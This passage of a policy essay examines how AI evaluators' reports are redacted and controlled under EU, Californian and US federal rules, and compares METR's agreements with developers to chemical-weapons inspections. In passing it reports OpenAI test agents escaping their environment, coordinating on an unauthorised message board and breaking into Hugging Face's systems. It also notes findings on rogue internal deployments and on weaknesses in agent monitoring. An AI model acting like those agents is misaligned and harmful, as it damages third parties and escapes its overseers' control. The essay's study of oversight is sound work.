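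The AI Office can't test every model, so the EU also relies on evaluators whom developers engage. The role of these evaluators depends on a voluntary code of practice that explains how a developer can comply with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it has to show that it complies by other means.

Signatories to the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer can skip this if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should have adequate access, which may include the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. According to Kodama and Chen,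 the code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires this report to include any available reports by outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A private contract can therefore keep an evaluator's report out of the developer's initial submission. The AI Office could still request the evaluator's report under Article 91 if it knew the report existed.

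The code also says that evaluators should keep control over the publication of their findings, and that a developer doesn't endorse their report by linking to it. The developer's own report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice prevents the developer from showing only the model's best behaviour, but five samples would miss most rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 50, five random samples have about a 10% chance of including an example.

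After releasing a model, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and meet certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. A signatory can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

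Thirty business days is about six weeks, far shorter than the year that American audit firms get to fix their faults in private. A delay gives the developer time to fix a flaw, but it does little about knowledge that stays dangerous, so protection there depends on the exception. The developer seems to decide first whether the exception applies.

The public gets less information than the AI Office does. Signatories to the code commit to publishing summaries of their risk reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The developer writes the summary and need not quote the evaluators' conclusions, so an evaluator who disagrees with it has to publish separately, if its contract allows.

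### California's SB 53 and its redactions

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage risk but doesn't require an outside audit. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to do so. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played. The framework is binding, and Kodama and Chen note that a developer that breaks it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Each fine is therefore at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

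The developer decides what to redact. The law permits redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it in the published version, as far as that reason allows, and must keep the redacted text for five years.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards to any model that correctly answers more than 20% of a set of dangerous biology questions. In the published version, it redacts the 20% as a trade secret and notes that it has removed a numerical threshold. A year later, it reports that its new model scored 26% and releases the model without adding safeguards. The developer has broken its promise, but someone who reads the published framework and the report can't tell.

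Someone in government would have to read the full text to check a developer's redactions. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) compared SB 53, shortly before it became law, with similar bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois. Only California's bill gave the state's attorney general no express right to request the unredacted document. Its five-year retention rule preserves evidence for an investigation but doesn't trigger one. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that a particular redaction had made a framework misleading, but that would be hard to argue without having seen the redacted text.

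Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office, usually within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year. Californians will probably learn about as much from it as Eastmere's neighbours learn from the OPCW's yearly totals.

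The duty to report is also narrow. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, say the break-in did not trigger the law's mandatory reporting, because a critical safety incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. The public learned of the break-in because the companies disclosed it.

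### Who may break silence

An OPCW inspector who thinks a report is wrong has no lawful way to tell the public. The AI laws give more protection to people who want to warn the authorities, but they don't protect everyone equally. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing risk when they report a substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and companies may not use contracts to stop them. This protection probably doesn't cover outside evaluators who carry out audits, because they aren't the developer's employees.

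The EU's code is broader. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risk gained through work for the company, as Kodama and Chen quote it. An evaluator under contract could fairly claim to be covered, but the code is voluntary. The EU's whistleblowing law offers stronger protection to workers whose contracts fall under EU law, so it may not protect the many evaluators who work in the United States or Britain.

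### New York, Illinois and the newer American bills

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for yearly independent audits. California added SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. Bills on frontier AI in Congress include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and Goyal and colleagues note that some bills in Congress would require audits of the most advanced developers.

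In theory, an audit requirement can also help with redactions. The Illinois and Michigan bills that Hattingh studied in 2025 would have had a "reputable third-party auditor" check each year whether the developer had followed its own framework and, to a lesser extent, the law, including its rules on redaction. Hattingh doubted that this would achieve much. Deciding whether something is a trade secret takes evidence and legal argument, and an auditor chosen by the developer may have neither the expertise nor the wish to contest the developer's claim. An auditor could more easily answer a factual question, such as whether the model's score is above or below the redacted threshold. That check would catch the developer in the biology example, and nobody would have to rule on trade secrecy.

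### The White House framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews powerful models before their release. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that officials finished the framework by 1 August and previewed it to selected companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. An earlier plan for a compulsory 90-day review had been reduced to a voluntary 30-day window. According to Semafor, officials told the companies at a briefing that the government would not publish the framework.

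The older regimes have no secrecy of this kind. The IAEA and the OPCW keep most of their findings confidential, but anyone can read the agreements that govern their inspections, and the OPCW publishes its confidentiality policy. An outsider can therefore criticise the rule that gives Britain only a few days to comment on a report about Eastmere. But nobody outside the government and the selected companies can tell whether an AI developer may respond to a bad review, or who in government may read its secrets.

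More than 25 organisations protested in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped lead. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to Public Citizen, on the left. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but asked it to publish the standards, requirements and structure of the review. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would favour those companies. A small developer that doesn't know what the reviewers will ask for can't prepare, and Semafor reports concern in the industry that such firms may not volunteer. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the document.

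The White House did not tell Semafor why it decided not to publish the framework. The best argument for secrecy, given by The Next Web, is that publication would show hostile governments and criminals what the reviewers check and what they overlook. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to conceal who conducts the review, how long it takes or whether the developer may reply, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing these. The OPCW faces adversaries at least as capable, and it has protected its inspection reports while publishing its procedures.

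On 29 September 2026 the president and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary one-page accord with no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The signatories thus accepted outside audits in principle, but one page can't settle much about how they work; the OPCW's confidentiality annex alone is longer. Companies will have to agree with their auditors on what the auditor may see, who may remove material from the report and whether anyone outside the board will read it. A company can also replace an auditor that insists on publication.

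### The rules side by side

In this table, "silent" means the rules don't address the question, and "unpublished" means they may address it but the public can't check.

| Rules | Who examines | What they may see | Who may redact, and why | Developer's reply | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on Commission evaluations (2026) | AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission | Up to everything that employees can, including weights | Commission rules on companies' claims of business secrecy | At least 21 days before a fine; silent on draft evaluations | Silent on evaluation findings |
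| EU code of practice (2025) | Independent evaluators engaged by the developer | "Adequate" access, which may include internals and the least guarded version | Developer, in its public summary, for commercial and safety reasons | Silent | Developer's summary where needed; evaluators control their own findings |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | No outside audit required | Whatever the developer agrees to | Developer, for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal duties | Doesn't arise, since the developer writes the documents | Framework and a report on each new model |
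| White House framework (2026) | Federal government, if the developer volunteers | Models before release, on unpublished terms | Unpublished | Unpublished | Framework itself unpublished |

The European rules are most detailed where a company faces a fine, because EU law has long protected companies that the Commission accuses of breaking competition law. They give the least detail on audits that end without an accusation, which are likely to be the most common kind.

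### How a trade-secret exemption can empty a transparency duty

Trade secrets are the most contentious ground for redaction because the legal definition is broad. In American law, information generally qualifies if its owner keeps it secret and gains commercially from the secrecy. Hattingh points out that the definition can cover a developer's training data, its failed experiments and even the fact that it is working on a particular capability. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and staff diversity data.

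He sees two dangers in this. The first is overclaiming, where a developer removes a passage that is merely embarrassing and the redaction stands because nobody tests the claim. The second would remain even if every developer were honest. A law may require a developer to describe how it tests its models, but a new testing method can be a genuine trade secret. If a competitor could copy the method from a one-sentence description, the developer could lawfully remove the whole description, and the public would learn nothing about whether the test was any good.

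The developers' first argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training method would lose its advantage to every competitor at once, including foreign ones that publish nothing. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary API access has let outsiders copy a model's abilities, extract its training data and get around its safeguards, so the companies' fear of exposure has some basis. Another argument is that requiring developers to publish any safety test they invented would weaken their incentive to invent one, because a developer could let its rivals pay for the work and then copy it.

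These are good reasons to protect methods, but much weaker reasons to protect results. A rival that learns a model failed a test may win some customers, but it can't use that knowledge to build a better model. Preventing theft and misuse doesn't require a trade-secret exemption either, since SB 53 has separate exemptions for cybersecurity and public safety. The argument about incentives is stronger, but it applies less to safety tests than to training methods, because the public usually benefits when competitors copy a good safety test.

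Hattingh proposes barring developers from redacting a trade secret that the public needs to know to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. He would keep the other grounds for redaction. He also wants developers to send each proposed redaction to the attorney general, who could challenge it after hearing from the developer. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest trade secret claims, and members of the public can petition it to do so. A state would have few documents to review because there are only a handful of large AI developers, but its lawyers would need technical help to judge them.

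If a public-interest exception to redaction failed, the most likely reason would be that developers wrote less in their frameworks. SB 53 gives them considerable freedom over how much detail to include, and they can be fined for breaking whatever they promise. A company that can't redact a precise threshold may replace it with a vague promise to take "appropriate measures". The exception would therefore work better with a list of required contents, like the one that protects test-ban inspection reports. If the law required every framework to state its thresholds, developers could not omit or redact them.

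### Trade secrets as property

The Constitution may limit American legislators who want to narrow the exemption later, because it forbids the government to take private property, including trade secrets, without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. It held that disclosing the data could be a taking only if the law had promised secrecy when Monsanto submitted them, because otherwise the company had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

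Hattingh concludes that states should write a public-interest exception into their AI laws from the start, because a law that always defers to trade secrets gives developers an expectation of secrecy that courts may later protect. He cites a federal appeals court that in 2002 struck down a Massachusetts law on publishing cigarette ingredients. The state had never explicitly promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court found that they could expect it because the law had traditionally let them keep their recipes secret.

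The danger is limited because the Monsanto ruling also means that a legislature can change the terms for information that companies create or submit afterwards, and AI models become outdated so quickly that old secrets soon matter little. The Supreme Court did not stop the agency from disclosing the older data, but held that Monsanto could seek compensation. The question in such a case may therefore be how much the state has to pay. For a method worth billions of dollars, that amount could still deter a state from disclosing it.

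### How much secret access an auditor needs

The dispute would be easier to settle if auditors could work without access to the most valuable secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, its access to the internals of the model it examined, and the number of queries it could make.

In one task, the artificial auditors estimated whether 1,650 simple models treated two groups of people differently. Extra questions and computing power helped more than seeing inside the models. In another, they had to detect when a developer had substituted a false answer for the model's real one. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive in this task. In the third, they tried to tell when four large language models were lying. Seeing one internal layer provided most of the improvement, and seeing more added little. More access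 did not always help with kinds of lies that the auditors hadn't been trained on.

The first two tasks used tiny models built for the experiment, so the results aren't enough to set a rule for frontier models. But they support treating audits differently depending on their purpose. Extra queries may be a fair substitute for a model's weights when an auditor is measuring bias, but they are inadequate when the auditor has to check whether the developer is reporting its model's answers honestly. A dishonest developer would have most reason to offer queries instead of weights in the second case. The laws mostly don't distinguish between these purposes. The EU's regulation comes closest, because it ties access to each evaluation's objectives and lets the Commission decide what they require.

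## What AI developers and their evaluators have agreed

The laws leave most questions about publication to private contracts between developers and outside evaluators. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Unlike the test-ban treaty, such a contract need not list what the evaluator's report must contain.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, has the best-documented terms. It is funded by donations and takes no fee from the companies it examines, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR usually describes its terms in its reports, so outsiders can follow how they have changed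 since 2025.

### From approval to redaction

In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5 as OpenAI was releasing the model. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. OpenAI therefore had a right of consent, which is a stronger right than any inspected party has over an OPCW or PCAOB report.

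METR stated that no redaction had affected its conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions in reply to a reader. They covered details and wording from an "assurance checklist" about the model, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. The list revealed nothing confidential, and it helps readers judge how much the redactions matter. The missing context is probably unimportant, but the missing checklist material matters more because the value of a developer's assurance depends on its exact wording.

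METR obtained better terms for a pilot assessment in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very robust.

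METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The anti-torture committee announces its visits, but companies in METR's pilot could leave silently at any time before they approved the use of their information. The option to leave silently weakens the public report more than the redactions do. If a fifth company had joined, read an alarming private report and left, the public report would have looked the same. A reader therefore can't treat the four companies in it as a fair sample of the industry.

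METR discloses other compromises. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it calls a subjective judgement, so the report doesn't mention the removal of some "interesting pieces of color". It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Cutting weak claims is good editing, but METR mentions cutting only unflattering ones. If it kept flattering claims of the same quality, the report was slightly more favorable to the companies than the evidence justified.

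One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is a fair description of a voluntary scheme. However, four competing companies agreed to this one, and METR published a conclusion that none of them would have chosen to publicize.

### Six days at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a harder test of these arrangements. OpenAI let three outsiders study how its agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out their findings and the conditions they worked under.

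The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was still incomplete. They returned on 15 and 16 August and received a more complete set of transcripts. By the end they had about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

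If the team had stopped after two days, it would have written its public report from data it later found incomplete. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but the work depended heavily on its goodwill. The evaluators could ask for missing records and complain in a private report, whereas an American audit inspector can demand such records. At the end, the team knew its data still missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

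OpenAI also set the period that the team could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but no independent view of whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. The team took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

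The two sides agreed at the start that the report could outline the scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Nearly everything the team learned inside the company was non-public, so OpenAI could redact almost the whole report.

OpenAI used the right most visibly on the agents' reasoning. The team's private report quoted more than 100 raw excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The team paraphrased others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning it was unsure of. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of a name that one agent had given itself, and notes in the report mark these cuts.

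Paraphrase protects a secret while preserving the substance of a finding, but readers have to trust whoever wrote it. They can at least see from the brackets where to be careful. Suppose an agent's raw reasoning was "this may be out of scope", and an evaluator paraphrased it as an admission that the attack was out of scope. The paraphrase would make the misconduct look more deliberate, and only someone who could see the original would notice.

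OpenAI's reason for the limit is hard to assess from outside. Competitors can train their own models on another model's reasoning, but 70 more short excerpts would barely help them do that. The excerpts might have revealed something about how OpenAI trained an unreleased model that took part in the attack, which would be a better reason for the limit.

### What the redaction statement covers

The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted no further information that was important to the conclusions. The team and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction in the text, and the statement deals with any important redactions they could not agree how to describe. It can therefore be true even if OpenAI removed important information, as long as the text notes the removal.

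In a report on Eastmere, the inspectors could write "we have removed the composition of the catalyst, which explains the high yield" and still declare that they had noted every important redaction. That would be honest and useful, because the reader would know which part of the argument to take on trust.

The statement does not cover information that OpenAI never supplied, or edits to the report. Wijk and colleagues say that they corrected the report after feedback from OpenAI and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. An inspected party's feedback often improves a draft, but a change in emphasis can affect a reader's impression as much as a deletion can. For example, an author could move a damaging fact from the first page to an appendix without redacting anything.

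The report also acknowledges that its authors knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims.

OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on the team's findings. The team did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope, so the evaluators could not correct anything it said about them. Readers had to compare two separate documents, much as governments must when Iran replies to the IAEA.

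### Whether the compromise was worth it

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The admission in the paper supports her. Evaluators who worry about being invited back can feel pressure even if the developer never threatens them.

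Their worry has some merit, because the public would know less if a report ended all future investigations. But the same argument can justify softening a report too much. Worse findings are more likely to put off the next developer, so the pressure to soften a report is greatest when its findings are serious and most need to be stated plainly.

Some evidence suggests that candour did not end the relationship with OpenAI. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found new weaknesses. This doesn't show what would have happened if the August report had been harsher.

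Cotra (2026) defended the August report a month later in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing in her own name. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Publication, she says, would let competing developers copy safety practices that work, and let scientists outside the companies, who don't profit from faster development, join the debate. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from one that a company chose because it was friendly.

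By this standard, she thinks the August report did well and that a careful reader's interpretation of it is about as good as hers. She concedes that the team published an appendix on its methods but not its code or the instructions it gave its AI tools. This matters because the team relied heavily on these tools, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read transcripts too long for three people to read. Her claim is still plausible for the main findings, which rest on large counts, but less so for the agents' motives, where the reader sees a few dozen excerpts that the team chose.

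The report made the seriousness of the incident clear. It revealed that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. But Hugging Face and OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI had less to gain from hiding the details. A serious incident that nobody outside the company knew about would be a better test of whether a wide right of redaction is safe.

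### The dispute over editorial control

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He wrote that they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days and promised assessors "editorial independence". It added that the developer and assessors should settle scope and access before testing and should disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and that the developer must still be able to protect sensitive information.

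That month the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published an open letter setting out its own minimum conditions: evaluators should control their findings, have broad access to developers and be protected from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Reuters reported in mid-October that as late as 5 October both companies had been privately negotiating for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, one of whom said Anthropic's position in some of its talks had shifted by 8 October.

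Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But for new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while both sides learned to work together. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

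Claims by unnamed people with a stake in a negotiation are weak evidence on their own, but Anthropic's answer confirms part of their account, since a right to approve a report is editorial control. OpenAI's answer leaves open how much it may redact. If a developer may remove any non-public fact, it doesn't need to approve the text, because it can remove almost everything an embedded evaluator is there to learn. The evaluator would still decide the report's conclusion but couldn't publish the evidence for it.

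Anthropic's argument for approving new firms' reports is that these firms may misunderstand how its models work, but a right of comment would be enough to correct such mistakes.

### Keeping an evaluator's knowledge from rivals

Reuters reported that the companies' main fear was that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having a developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

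Both measures would have drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to admit that the company skipped a safety test if a colleague is listening. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR had asked for private staff interviews, along with timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. A ban on working for two developers would burden a non-profit with few specialists more than a large firm. It would also make it harder to compare companies.

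The evaluator METR has its own confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed" (METR 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model or which company is developing it, and they refer to it by a codename. Like the OPCW's need-to-know rule, this limits what a careless or disloyal colleague could reveal. The policy protects METR's own affairs as well as technical secrets, since it also covers METR's funding and its dealings with developers.

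An evaluator can also lose secrets to thieves. On 31 August 2026, METR disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Each developer that gives an evaluator access to its files makes that evaluator a more attractive target, and a non-profit can't easily match the security of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

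### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic published its new terms on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

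Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged papers and the architecture of the models are off limits. Excluding customer data and privileged papers would be just as reasonable at Eastmere.

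The exclusion of model architecture is more contentious. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong reason, after internal approval. That is close to managed access, but Anthropic decides whether the reason is strong enough. In return, the six evaluators have signed binding confidentiality agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

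Anthropic can't veto what the METR team publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it can require redactions only in "narrow, predefined categories". METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

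The right to criticise a redaction is an important addition to the terms of the August investigation. Readers can learn from a redaction statement whether a cut matters to the conclusions, but not whether the company had a good reason for it, and even an important cut may be reasonable. If the evaluator also judges the company's reason, readers can tell whether it accepts the secret as necessary or thinks the company is hiding something.

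Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access and publication rights. At the lowest level, an evaluator carries out a narrow review and needs the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, it sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge in public. Only METR has the highest level, which adds the access of an employee and has similar publication rights.

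SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and by October was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 edition. NDTV reports that Anthropic would consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after this review. A trial period is sensible because a careless disclosure could help someone carry out an attack, but a right to redact dangerous details would meet that concern without giving Anthropic control over SecureBio's conclusions. The trial also gives SecureBio a reason to soften its criticism, because Anthropic will decide whether to move it to a higher level.

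Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. METR has less power than a bank examiner, because it is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. But METR can speak more freely, because bank regulators normally keep an examiner's report on a particular bank secret.

### Who pays Faculty

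On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to test models and their safeguards, attack them to find weaknesses, and assess whether they behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

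The announcement did not specify what Faculty would see or how it would report, and Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for either. In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report". Anthropic's right to approve new firms' reports makes those reports harder to trust.

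Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, including financial independence from the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people at Faculty whose jobs depend on the contract may be more reluctant to offend Anthropic. Financial auditors also depend on fees from the companies they audit, but the PCAOB inspects them.

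METR avoids fees, and its donors had promised about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could displease a developer without running short of money. But it needs developers' cooperation to do its most valuable work.

### The November assessment

METR published its most heavily redacted assessment on 5 November 2026, after spending about 11 weeks studying whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of the acceleration came from AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal surveys, and METR interviewed about 15 staff members. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR.

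METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

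METR could still publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

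The redactions left the forecast much harder to check than the claim about speed. METR published a measure of the speed, which showed that scores on an index of Anthropic's benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A serious bottleneck is one of the main things that could slow recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build ever better successors.

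Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

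His argument is stronger than most claims of trade secrecy. Readers of the Hugging Face report could follow the main events without learning how OpenAI trains its models. In the November assessment, the confidential information was itself the evidence, as with Eastmere's yield. Cotra wants evaluators to publish evidence so that developers can copy one another's safety practices, but publishing it in this case might also have helped them learn from one another how to move faster.

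The same cuts also protected Anthropic's lead while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. An outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular cut. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting any report, and he suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

METR's terms had by then changed several times, and not always in the direction of greater freedom.

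| Assessment | Developer's power over the text | What METR could disclose about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Approval of the whole report | That they had not affected its conclusions; later, a list of them |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redaction of its own non-public information, with a silent exit | Those METR considered highly relevant |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Redaction of anything non-public beyond the outline of scope and terms | Individual cuts, in wording agreed with OpenAI, and whether any important ones remained undescribed |
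| Anthropic's rate of progress, November 2026 | Redaction of anything non-public | That they existed and whether findings depended on them |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redaction in narrow, predefined categories | Their character and whether METR thought them justified |

The November assessment appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced the narrower categories, but McCandlish said the work had begun well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it.

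Wide redaction rights did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR also reviewed the company's August risk report, after reading a private version of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. It judged that the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL reported.

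METR acts as a neutral referee in such a review, as it had for Anthropic in October 2025, when it worked from both redacted and unredacted drafts of a company report on the risk of sabotage by its models (METR, 2025). For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 risk report, METR considered five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could cut whatever it wished from its own report, but it had to expect METR to tell readers if the result was misleading.

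By 23 November 2026, METR had listed no publications described as the work of its embedded team. Readers will not be able to judge how narrow Anthropic's categories are in practice until that team publishes something the company would rather remove.

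## Which inspection rules would work for AI developers

METR's contracts have given developers a different power over the text almost every time, so it is tempting to take over a settled set of rules from the older inspectorates. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Inspectorates learn secrets and still produce findings that outsiders can rely on.
2. Their rules on access, secrecy, redaction and reply make this possible.
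3. Outside audits of AI developers face the same conflict between secrecy and credible findings.
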